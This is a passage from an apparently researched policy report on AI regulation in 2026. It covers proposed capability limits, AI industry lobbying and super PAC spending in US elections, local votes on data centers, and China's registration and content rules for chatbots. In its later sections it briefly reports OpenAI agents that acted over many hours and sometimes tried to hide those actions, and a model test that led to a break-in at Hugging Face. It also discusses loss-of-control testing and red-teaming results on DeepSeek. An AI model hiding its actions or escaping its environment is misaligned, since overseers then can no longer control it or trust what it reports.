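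A limit also needs a measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of eight is roughly as uncertain about each next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Lower scores mean better predictions, so developers could agree not to go below a certain number without stronger safeguards.

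Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures on December 4 and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A perplexity limit would also push developers toward reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at completing tasks without improving its prediction of ordinary text. A developer could then stay within the limit while building a more dangerous model.

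No American institution ordered either company to do any of this. Public alarm and the prospect of new laws may have influenced them, but Anthropic can begin its training run in January without anyone's permission. Under OpenAI's plan, competitors would agree to hold back their products, which might violate antitrust law unless Congress grants an exemption.

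## Industry lobbying, super PACs and the 2026 elections

Lobbyists do much of their work while legislators and governors are still deciding what a bill should contain. This work is less visible than blocking a bill in the Senate, which a senator has to do in public. Since 2025, AI companies and investors have also spent heavily on elections.

### Lobbying in the states

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, all opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill to regulate frontier AI models. *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* reports that the AI Alliance, a group of developers, academics and nonprofits, also opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments instead. In August 2024 legislators dropped a planned state agency for frontier models, removed criminal penalties for false statements to the state, and limited the attorney general's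 power to seek penalties before harm occurred. Anthropic then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI still opposed the bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it despite the changes.

New York's RAISE Act had many of the same opponents. The AI Alliance (2025) warned legislators that the bill would undermine the state's role as a hub for AI innovation. Eight trade associations and policy groups asked the state to rely on existing laws and industry best practices (R Street Institute, *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*). Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like this one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

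Andreessen Horowitz backed a more aggressive campaign by the American Innovators Network. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that the group had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in 2025 and spent more than $100,000 on digital ads against the act and other New York bills, with its Google ads alone appearing more than 6 million times. Those sums are small for a firm that invests billions. The American Prospect reported that the group also texted New Yorkers, urging them to oppose the act.

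Governor Hochul was raising money for her re-election while she considered the act. Jason Winshell reported in San Francisco Public Press that she made a fundraising trip to San Francisco with help from Ron Conway, an investor who backed the largest AI super PAC network. Supporters of the act raised money for her too. Alex Bores, its sponsor in the Assembly, co-hosted an event in October 2025 that brought in nearly $250,000.

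Hochul's deal with the sponsors removed the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. San Francisco Public Press and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describe several other cuts:

- annual audits by an independent third party
- a section protecting employees and contractors who report safety concerns
- the duty to report any theft of model weights, even if nobody was hurt
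- 90% of the maximum fines, which fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

Hochul's first proposal was almost identical to California's SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), but legislators won back some stronger provisions. Under the final act, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a current disclosure statement and paying a fee toward the regulator's costs.

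It is hard to say how much of the weakening the lobbyists caused. The public did not demand it, since 84% of New Yorkers supported the act in polling and 73 of the 79 letters to legislators favored it. Andrew Gounardes, its sponsor in the state Senate, said he felt "a lot of pressure from the VC [venture capital] community". But Hochul also had legitimate reasons to copy California. Developers would find one set of rules easier to follow, and Trump had signed his order against state AI laws eight days before she signed the act.

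California legislators had already weakened their own text in the same way. Shortly before SB 53 passed, and after complaints from industry lobbyists, they removed its audit requirement, cut its fines and narrowed its whistleblower protections. New York then copied the weakened text, so lobbying in California weakened New York's law too. Lobbyists don't always want a weaker law, though. Anthropic publicly supported SB 53 and spent $200,000 lobbying on it.

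The sums are larger in Washington. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), an NPR report, gives figures from the nonprofit Issue One. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia together spent $50.9 million on federal lobbying in 2025, though Meta and Alphabet also lobby on many subjects besides AI. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.56 million, more than four times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $1.02 million, nearly twice as much. The super PAC Leading the Future raised $25 million that quarter, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

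### Two networks of super PACs

A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Two super PAC networks with ties to rival developers did most of the AI-related spending in the 2026 congressional primaries.

Leading the Future, a super PAC network launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single national framework that would override state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. Its Think Big arm is for Democrats, and its American Mission arm is for Republicans. In April 2026, the network announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million.

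Super PAC money can be hard to trace through election filings. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites The Intercept's finding that the super PAC's network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, followed a few months later. It is led by two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, had raised $80 million by June 2026 and does not disclose its donors. Anthropic disclosed its own contributions, which *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) puts at $40 million.

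Anthropic stipulated that the nonprofit could not use its money on elections. This restriction is weaker than it seems, because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for public education and spend more of its other money on candidates. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that the nonprofit gave nearly $10 million to its super PAC for Democrats in the second quarter of 2026. Dario Amodei also gave $1 million to another of the network's super PACs.

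The two networks disagree less than their advertising suggests. In CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), Carson accepts that Congress could override state laws as part of a comprehensive federal approach. Leading the Future supports the final, weaker version of the RAISE Act. The networks disagree over how much the federal government must require of developers before states give up their own rules.

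Meta has concentrated on state elections. Its super PACs were prepared to spend $65 million in 2026 on candidates in states including California, Illinois and Texas, and it created a separate $10 million committee with Google for California's legislative races. This spending makes sense for Meta because state campaigns are usually much cheaper than campaigns for Congress, and states have written nearly all the binding American rules on frontier AI.

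### Alex Bores and New York's 12th District

In October 2025 Bores, a former engineer at the data company Palantir, entered the Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan. The district is safely Democratic, so the primary on June 23, 2026 was likely to decide who would represent it.

Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, arguing in one early ad that laws like his would "crush innovation". Stan puts Public First's spending in his favor at about $15 million. Jenkins reports $13 million for its main super PAC and nearly $19 million for three pro-Bores groups combined. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million on all their primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores's.

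Bores finished a close second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act too, and supports a moratorium on data centers.

Leading the Future could claim victory because its main target, Bores, had lost, and any legislator thinking of sponsoring a similar bill now knew that it might bring $8 million in attack ads. Public First could also claim victory, since the seat went to a supporter of the same law. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Nathan Calvin of Encode said that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin also found it remarkable that Leading the Future did not celebrate.

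The race is poor evidence about the effect of campaign spending. Bores's supporters heavily outspent his opponents and he still lost. His rise in the polls may owe as much to $15 million of friendly advertising as to any backlash. The result also does not show whether voters support regulation, since people who cared about AI safety could choose either man. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million to defeat Bores, but the winner had also sponsored the RAISE Act.

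### The November results

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the election cycle, an average of about $1.2 million per seat. Stan takes these figures from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the independent researcher Molly White. More than a quarter of the money went to the Bores race.

White also published a larger total of $250 million, which combines spending by AI and cryptocurrency groups. Crypto groups spent about $170 million of that, including $64 million in a failed attempt to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate in Ohio. Brown campaigned against data centers, but the crypto industry has different aims from the AI industry.

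AI groups mostly avoided close contests in the general election. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general election races. Leading the Future's biggest exception was South Carolina, where two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

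*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) separates AI money from crypto money in each race and gives a slightly lower figure for South Carolina. Besides the two main networks, White lists the conservative AI group Alliance for a Better Future and Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger regulation.

| Race | AI money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
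| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R), from Alliance for a Better Future | Rogers lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R), from Alliance for a Better Future | Collins lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary, from Public First | Marques lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary, from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her in the general election, from Guardrails Alliance | Buckhout lost |
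| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R), from Public First | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary, from Public First | Ricketts won |

The table suggests that Republicans did badly whichever side had helped them, which is a simpler explanation than Public First's claim that the results were "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms* (Yglesias, 2026) describes a very strong election for Democrats, who did more than four points better than public information had suggested. A few million dollars did not protect a Republican Senate candidate in a year like that, but the same money might have worked in a more even one.

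Super PACs can advertise a high success rate if they mostly support candidates who were going to win anyway. Suppose a group backs 90 candidates with a 95% chance of winning and ten with a 50% chance. It can expect about 90 victories in 100 races even if its money changes nothing. If it lost all ten close races, it could still expect to win about 85.

The crypto network Fairshake reported a success rate of roughly 92%, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that it won all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favorite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future had a similarly high early success rate. By July, 25 of its 28 candidates had won their primaries and only one had lost. This record is weak evidence of the network's influence unless we know how many of the 25 were already ahead. Networks may also back safe candidates to earn their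 goodwill once in office.

### The votes on data centers

On November 3, voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures on data centers, 21 of them in Ohio. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 40 of the measures went against development. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects.

Some of these measures are strict. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that four Ohio communities banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts and five banned all data centers. One of the five was Piqua, where Meta plans a $1 billion data center. Voters there also recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported the project. Other measures, including several in Illinois, were only advisory.

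Opponents presumably organized these votes where they expected to win, so 40 out of 41 overstates how much Americans agree. But in a March 2026 Gallup survey, seven in ten Americans still opposed building an AI data center in their area.

State governments can do more than towns. Hochul imposed the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centers in July. Texas matters more because it has about a quarter of the country's planned AI construction, according to a CNN figure cited in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026). Its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, told the state's environmental regulator on September 21 to stop issuing permits for data centers. He then lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had predicted he would lift the pause afterward.

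*Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026) reports that permits had resumed by November 16. One of the first was for a gas-fired power plant to serve a $24 billion data center planned by SpaceX, xAI's parent company. Hinojosa takes office on January 19 and has promised a moratorium until the legislature protects Texans. New laws would generally not take effect before September 2027.

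Probably none of this constrains how developers build their models. Voters told reporters they were worried about electricity, water, land and noise. Hinojosa wants data center companies to hire union labor, stop using nondisclosure agreements and show that households won't pay more for power. A developer could meet all these conditions and still release a model it had never tested for dangerous capabilities. A state could make permits depend on safety tests, much as Biden's 2025 order on federal land called for evaluations, but no state is known to have done so.

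Construction limits might still affect models indirectly, because training takes a great deal of computing power. Goldman Sachs estimated that the states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45% of planned American capacity. If all of them refused new projects, developers would have to train smaller models, train them less often or build elsewhere. For now they will probably build elsewhere. According to The Dispute Index's *Hinojosa's pause on new Texas data center approvals* (2026), Trump has said he will work with states that want the projects, and an industry group says its members will keep building. The Texas sites already under construction include a 6,400-megawatt one meant mostly for Anthropic.

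Even if the limits slowed developers down, they could either help or harm safety. Slower growth in computing power would give researchers and legislators more time. But safety work such as OpenAI's new monitoring also needs computing power, and a company short of chips might cut that work first.

Voters have changed where companies can build data centers and whom they have to persuade. Martin (2026), in *Texas Used to Be ‘the Best Place’ to Build Data Centers*, found that opposition had forced developers to seek permission from communities, which they had seldom needed before. This makes companies accountable to voters, but only for their use of land and electricity.

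### What voters wanted

Most Americans say they want more caution from AI companies. NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* cites a 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% supported AI safety even if it meant slower development. In a November 2026 NBC exit poll cited by Stanciuc, 76% of voters opposed a new data center in their community, and 56% said AI and data centers were a major or crucial factor in their choice of a candidate for Congress.

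The 56% figure may overstate how much AI affected votes, because it combines AI with data centers and so includes people whose only concern was their electricity bill. Voters can also call several issues major factors without any of them changing their vote. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, cautions that state and national races rarely depend on a single issue, and lists grocery prices and the Trump administration's conduct among voters' other concerns. Many of the people who disliked data centers would probably have voted for a Democrat anyway.

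Candidates supported by AI money often gave voters no chance to judge them on AI. Jenkins notes that most of the more than 175 ads in an advocacy group's library of AI super PAC ads do not discuss AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes an ad from the super PAC American Mission that presented a Republican congressional candidate as a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology investment only as a way to defeat China. The super PAC spent about $372,000 to air it, and the candidate won the nomination. His voters are unlikely to have meant to endorse light regulation of frontier models.

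No developer is known to have changed how it trains, tests or releases a model because of the election. Anthropic's training delay and OpenAI's proposal for capability limits came four weeks after the vote, so public hostility may have contributed. But OpenAI had started slowing some of its training in August.

### Whether money deters legislators

Leading the Future may not need to win many elections to deter legislators from backing AI bills. White told NPR that the winning side would use its victories "as sort of a threat towards other candidates". A legislator who sees a one in ten chance of facing $8 million in attack ads may decide that an AI bill isn't worth the risk, particularly if few constituents would notice that it was missing. Carson has said that Public First exists partly so that candidates can discuss AI policy without expecting the "Death Star" to appear.

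The crypto industry's experience suggests that super PAC spending can work for a while. The industry's super PACs helped defeat Sherrod Brown in 2024, and Congress then passed a stablecoin law that the industry wanted. Brown's return in 2026 should make lawmakers less afraid of the next super PAC threat.

The evidence of deterrence on AI is mixed. The strongest sign is the weakening of the RAISE Act, but Hochul had other reasons to weaken it, and neither sponsor gave up on regulation. In Utah, the White House pressed Republican state representative Doug Fiefia to drop an AI transparency bill. He attacked AI super PAC money in his campaign for the state Senate and won his race in June. Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed an audit requirement into law shortly after Bores lost, although OpenAI's support for the bill made signing it less risky.

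These examples overrepresent legislators who defied a threat, because those who quietly decide against writing a bill don't make news. A better test would compare the number of AI safety bills legislators sponsored before and after August 2025, and check whether it fell most among those likely to face a competitive primary.

Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election, enough to repeat its campaign against Bores twice. The Democrats who take control of Congress in January have less reason to fear the network, since many of them won while campaigning against data centers. But they will need some Republican votes to pass most bills through the Senate, and the network could spend against Republicans who cooperate in their next primary.

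## China's binding registration and content rules

China has no competitive elections for AI developers to spend money on. The rules for developers come mostly from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, which can issue binding rules with other ministries without a legislative vote. Since 2022 it has built a system in which companies must register a chatbot with the state before opening it to the public, which no American law requires for any AI model.

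### From recommendation feeds to chatbots

The first rules took effect on March 1, 2022, nine months before ChatGPT appeared, and covered algorithms that decide what people see online. The *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022) require companies to give prominence to content that fits "mainstream value orientations" and to let users switch recommendations off. They also ban companies from using algorithms to lead minors into addiction or to charge customers unreasonably different prices.

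The 2022 provisions also created a registry. A company whose algorithm has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" must register it within ten working days of launch. The filing must describe the algorithm's type and use and include a self-assessment. If a company refuses to correct a violation, the regulator can fine it up to 100,000 yuan, or about $14,000.

The second set of rules, which took effect in January 2023, covers "deep synthesis", meaning technology that generates or alters text, images, sound or video. The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), available in English in AGORA, a Georgetown University database of AI laws, require companies to verify their users' identities, review both user input and system output, and label output that might mislead people. App stores must help enforce the rules by checking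 that a service has completed its security assessment and registered.

The CAC and six other agencies then wrote rules for generative AI, which took effect on August 15, 2023. According to the translation in AGORA, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and block content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or promotes ethnic hatred. Providers must also prevent discrimination when they choose training data and optimize a model, and get consent to use personal information. If a service produces illegal content, the provider must stop it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities.

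These measures were milder than the draft the CAC had published that April. The draft would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate. The final text requires them to take effective steps to improve its accuracy, and it exempts research and internal use.

Labeling rules took effect on September 1, 2025. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) describes two kinds of label, one that people can see or hear and one hidden in the file's metadata. Social media platforms must look for the hidden label and warn users when they find it. Nobody may maliciously remove a label or supply tools for doing so. Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025) explains that a mandatory national standard sets out the technical details.

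Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026 and raised the maximum fine for the worst failures to remove illegal content to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million. The state also extended its rules to AI companions, effective July 15. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree, reports that companies may not design a companion to replace real social contact, control users psychologically or make them dependent. In the United States, families had to sue chatbot companies over similar harms.

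### How a chatbot gets registered

A company that has trained its own model and wants to offer it to the mainland public applies to the CAC's office in its province. The provincial office reviews the application and passes it to the national CAC for a decision. A company that builds an app on someone else's registered model deals only with the local office.

The application contains a safety self-assessment, the user agreement, the company's rules for labeling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Since 2025, the company has also had to explain in the application how its service marks AI-generated content. Officials can ask where the training data came from and how the algorithm works.

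The tests come from a national standard that took effect in November 2025. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by another Georgetown group, gives the numbers:

- **Training data:** The company must reject any source in which more than 5% of sampled content is illegal or "unhealthy". After filtering, people check at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and 96% must be acceptable.
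- **Keywords:** The list used for filtering needs at least 10,000 entries, updated weekly.
- **Answers:** A bank of at least 2,000 questions covers 31 risks. Evaluators check the model's answers to at least 1,000 of them by hand and at least 1,000 by software, and 90% must be acceptable each time.
- **Refusals:** The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer. Each sample has at least 300 questions.

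Because of the limit on refusals, a general-purpose chatbot that changes the subject whenever politics comes up could fail. The questions a model should answer include ones about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs.

The standard is officially a recommendation, but one of its stated purposes is to support registration, so a company that ignores it may be unable to launch. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and a police research institute helped draft it. American developers have even more freedom under California's SB 53, because each company writes its own safety framework, while China's standard sets the same minimum score for every company. CSET doubts that the regulator can enforce the stricter parts, because competition is fierce and companies replace their models quickly.

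On paper, the rules require registration rather than a license, and the 2022 procedure that the generative AI measures refer to lets a company register after launch. In practice, the CAC treats registration as permission. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only on August 31, after the regulator had approved it. Apple Intelligence launched in the United States in October 2024 but did not complete registration in China until July 2026, when it was among the first seven on-device phone services to do so. Trade tensions and Apple's need for a Chinese partner may explain part of that delay.

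If a company launches a service without approval, app stores are supposed to remove it and the CAC can order the company to suspend it. The regulator can also have foreign services blocked if they break the rules.

Approval has become common. According to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), 748 services had registered by the end of 2025, 446 of them that year. By October 31, 2026, the total had reached 1,245, plus 955 apps built on registered models, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The regulator's notices list approvals but not refusals, so outsiders cannot tell how many companies had to change a model before it passed.

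### What the regulator punishes

In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against what it calls AI chaos. Its first targets included unregistered models, weak content filters, missing labels and the poisoning of training data. By July regulators had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents and taken down nine datasets, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). Huawei's app store added a check for registration and labels.

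The second phase was about what people published. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) reports that regulators removed 5.61 million items and acted against 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. Examples included fake disaster footage, celebrities' faces pasted onto vulgar videos, violent cartoons aimed at children, and AI remakes of *Journey to the West* that distort its heroes. Several sites also hosted pornographic chatbots, and regulators could warn, fine or close sites that refused to clean up.

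These numbers are far larger than anything in American AI enforcement, but most of the cases in the second phase involve ordinary users' accounts. Xinhua mentions leading developers such as DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba only as companies that had improved their controls. Neither report describes a penalty for training a model with dangerous abilities or for losing control of one.

### What the tests leave out

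The 31 risks in the standard fall into five groups:

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false information |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Privacy, reputation, physical or mental health |
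| Unreliability in sensitive services | 2 | Wrong or useless medical or financial answers |

The list does not include loss of control, and it does not mention biological weapons or cyberattacks by name. A question about making a virus might count under terrorism or harm to health, but a company could meet the minimum for each category without asking one. The pass mark is also too lenient for such questions, because it allows one bad answer in ten. That rate may be tolerable for regional stereotypes, but it is far too high for instructions on spreading a disease.

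The writers of the Chinese standard knew about these dangers. The February 2024 technical document on which they based it urged companies to watch for AI that can deceive people or copy itself, and for the use of AI to make biological and chemical weapons. The document prescribed no tests for these dangers, and the 2025 standard contains no corresponding requirements.

The exemption for research and internal use is the larger gap. In a scholarly article, Zou and Zhang describe the 2023 measures as aimed at risks from public-facing services, particularly content. A developer can therefore train a model of any size and use it internally without registering it. A Chinese company could have run the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in without registering the model.

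Other Chinese laws would apply to parts of such an accident. Hacking is a crime. Since November 2025, ordinary network operators have had four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident to the authorities, while SB 53 allows 15 days for most critical safety incidents. Ethics rules from 2023 also require outside expert review of some research, including work on highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger people. But these rules do not require a developer to test whether its model can escape, or specify what the developer must do if it can.

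### Signs of concern about losing control

Chinese officials have begun to address these risks, so far mostly in non-binding documents. The committee behind the national standard published an advisory AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The second version covers the risks of AI escaping human control and helping people make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and it includes preventing loss of control among its principles.

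China may follow its present rules with an AI law. In July 2026 the national planning agency promised to speed up work on one, as Merits & Tree noted. It repeated the promise on November 3 and added that it would set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Those standards could cover training and internal use, which the present rules exempt. But the government listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out in 2025.

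That November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay matters more than an ordinary opinion piece because Party journals often prepare officials for a change of policy, but it has not required developers to do anything.

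### Two systems compared

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Needed in practice for services open to the mainland public | Not required, though export controls led Anthropic to disable two models for 18 days in June 2026 |
| Scope | Public services of any size, mostly for content | State laws on catastrophic risk from the largest models, including some internal use |
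| Speed | Generative AI rules in force less than nine months after ChatGPT's release | First state frontier law in force after just over three years |
| Independence of the enforcer | A regulator that is also a Communist Party office | Mostly elected state attorneys general, and courts that can rule against them |
| Challenging the state | Possible on paper, with no publicly known case over a model's registration | Common, and Anthropic won an injunction in under three weeks |

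A Chinese agency can write a rule in a few months, but it can weaken the rule just as quickly, as the CAC did between its draft and final measures in 2023. American legislation is slower, but a governor or president cannot repeal a statute alone once it has passed.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) doesn't answer to the developers it regulates, so its rules bind them, but it does answer to the Communist Party. It shares its staff with the office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, and both names appear at the foot of its registration notices. When the CAC began enforcing the 2022 algorithm rules, it sent its instructions to the cyberspace offices of provincial Party committees (DigiChina, *Notice on Conducting the ‘Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms’ Special Action*, 2022).

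The same leadership wants Chinese AI companies to win. The 2023 measures call for "tolerant and cautious" regulation and encourage companies to develop their own algorithms and chips. Shanghai offers vouchers that subsidize computing power, AI model use and training data purchases, under the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026). The Beijing Municipal Government boasts of more than 200 registered models in *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026). Because Beijing counts approvals as an industrial success, it has little reason to want its local office to refuse many models.

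The US government also sponsors the companies it oversees, but an American state can sue a developer that Washington is helping, as California did with OpenAI. A Chinese province that tried to restrain a company favored by the central leadership would be defying its superiors.

Some of the Party's interests favor caution, however. It has spent decades making sure that no organization in China can escape its control, and it would presumably want the same control over AI systems. This may be a stronger motive than anything in the registration rules, though it would have to compete with the fear of falling behind the United States.

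A Chinese company can sue a government agency under the Administrative Litigation Law, but the courts are under Party leadership and can't strike down a ministry's rules in such a case. This makes the rules more binding, because developers can't expect a judge to suspend them. Colorado, by contrast, replaced its AI law after xAI and the Justice Department sued.

But the state can also demand less caution, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic. A Chinese developer that refused such a demand could not expect a court to block most of the punishment, as a US court did for Anthropic, or count on newspapers to publish its side.

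### Does China constrain its developers more?

Chinese rules affect what goes into a public chatbot's training data, how the company tests the chatbot and when people can use it. American law has nothing comparable outside the improvised export controls of June 2026. The argument for an American lead assumes that developers in China face less pressure from public institutions, but that is wrong for legal pressure on chatbots.

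On the most severe risks, the written rules are slightly stronger in the United States than in China. SB 53 requires large developers to report on catastrophic risks, including those from internal use of their models, while China's registration rules do not. Neither country requires companies to get permission before training a frontier model.

Beijing's power goes beyond its written rules, however. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted what would have been the largest share sale in history, by the payments company Ant Group, two days before trading was due to begin. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had criticized them shortly before. Chinese AI executives know that the state can stop a company at short notice, with or without a law on AI. This power could greatly constrain developers if officials decided that a training run was too dangerous. There is no public record that they have done so,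 and companies can't plan their safety work around a standard they haven't been told about.

Some good evidence supports the opposite conclusion, that Chinese rules are only censorship and are irrelevant to safety. DeepSeek helped write the national standard, yet CAISI got one of its models to comply with nearly all overtly malicious requests, far more than American models did. A model can evidently satisfy a regulator who worries about subversion and still help a criminal. The comparison is a little unfair to the Chinese rules, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models and run them without the keyword filters that registered services must use.

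That conclusion goes too far, because the standard also requires companies to check models for hidden backdoors, audit their software for security flaws and watch for attempts to manipulate a model through its inputs. During the 2026 campaign, Xinhua praised the developer MiniMax for blocking people who tried to write viruses and phishing software with its AI. The same data filtering and refusal training that wrongly suppress political dissent can also legitimately keep a model from helping people make weapons.

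China could also use the registry to make companies test whether their models help people make biological weapons. It already has officials who review models, a common set of tests, app stores that check for approval and the power to suspend a service. It could add a category to the standard and set a much higher pass mark, while an American regulator would first need a new law to require such tests.

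Tests for loss of control would be harder to add. The current tests grade a model's answers to questions, but OpenAI's agents caused trouble through actions they took over many hours and sometimes tried to hide. Evaluators would have to watch a model carry out long tasks before the company used it widely, so they would need access to the company well before launch. The CAC would need different expertise and a rule that covers internal use.

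It would also have to decide how to handle open models. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, then the world's largest open model by parameter count, according to Merits & Tree. The CAC could order Moonshot to shut down its chatbot, but it could not recall copies of an open model that people had already downloaded.
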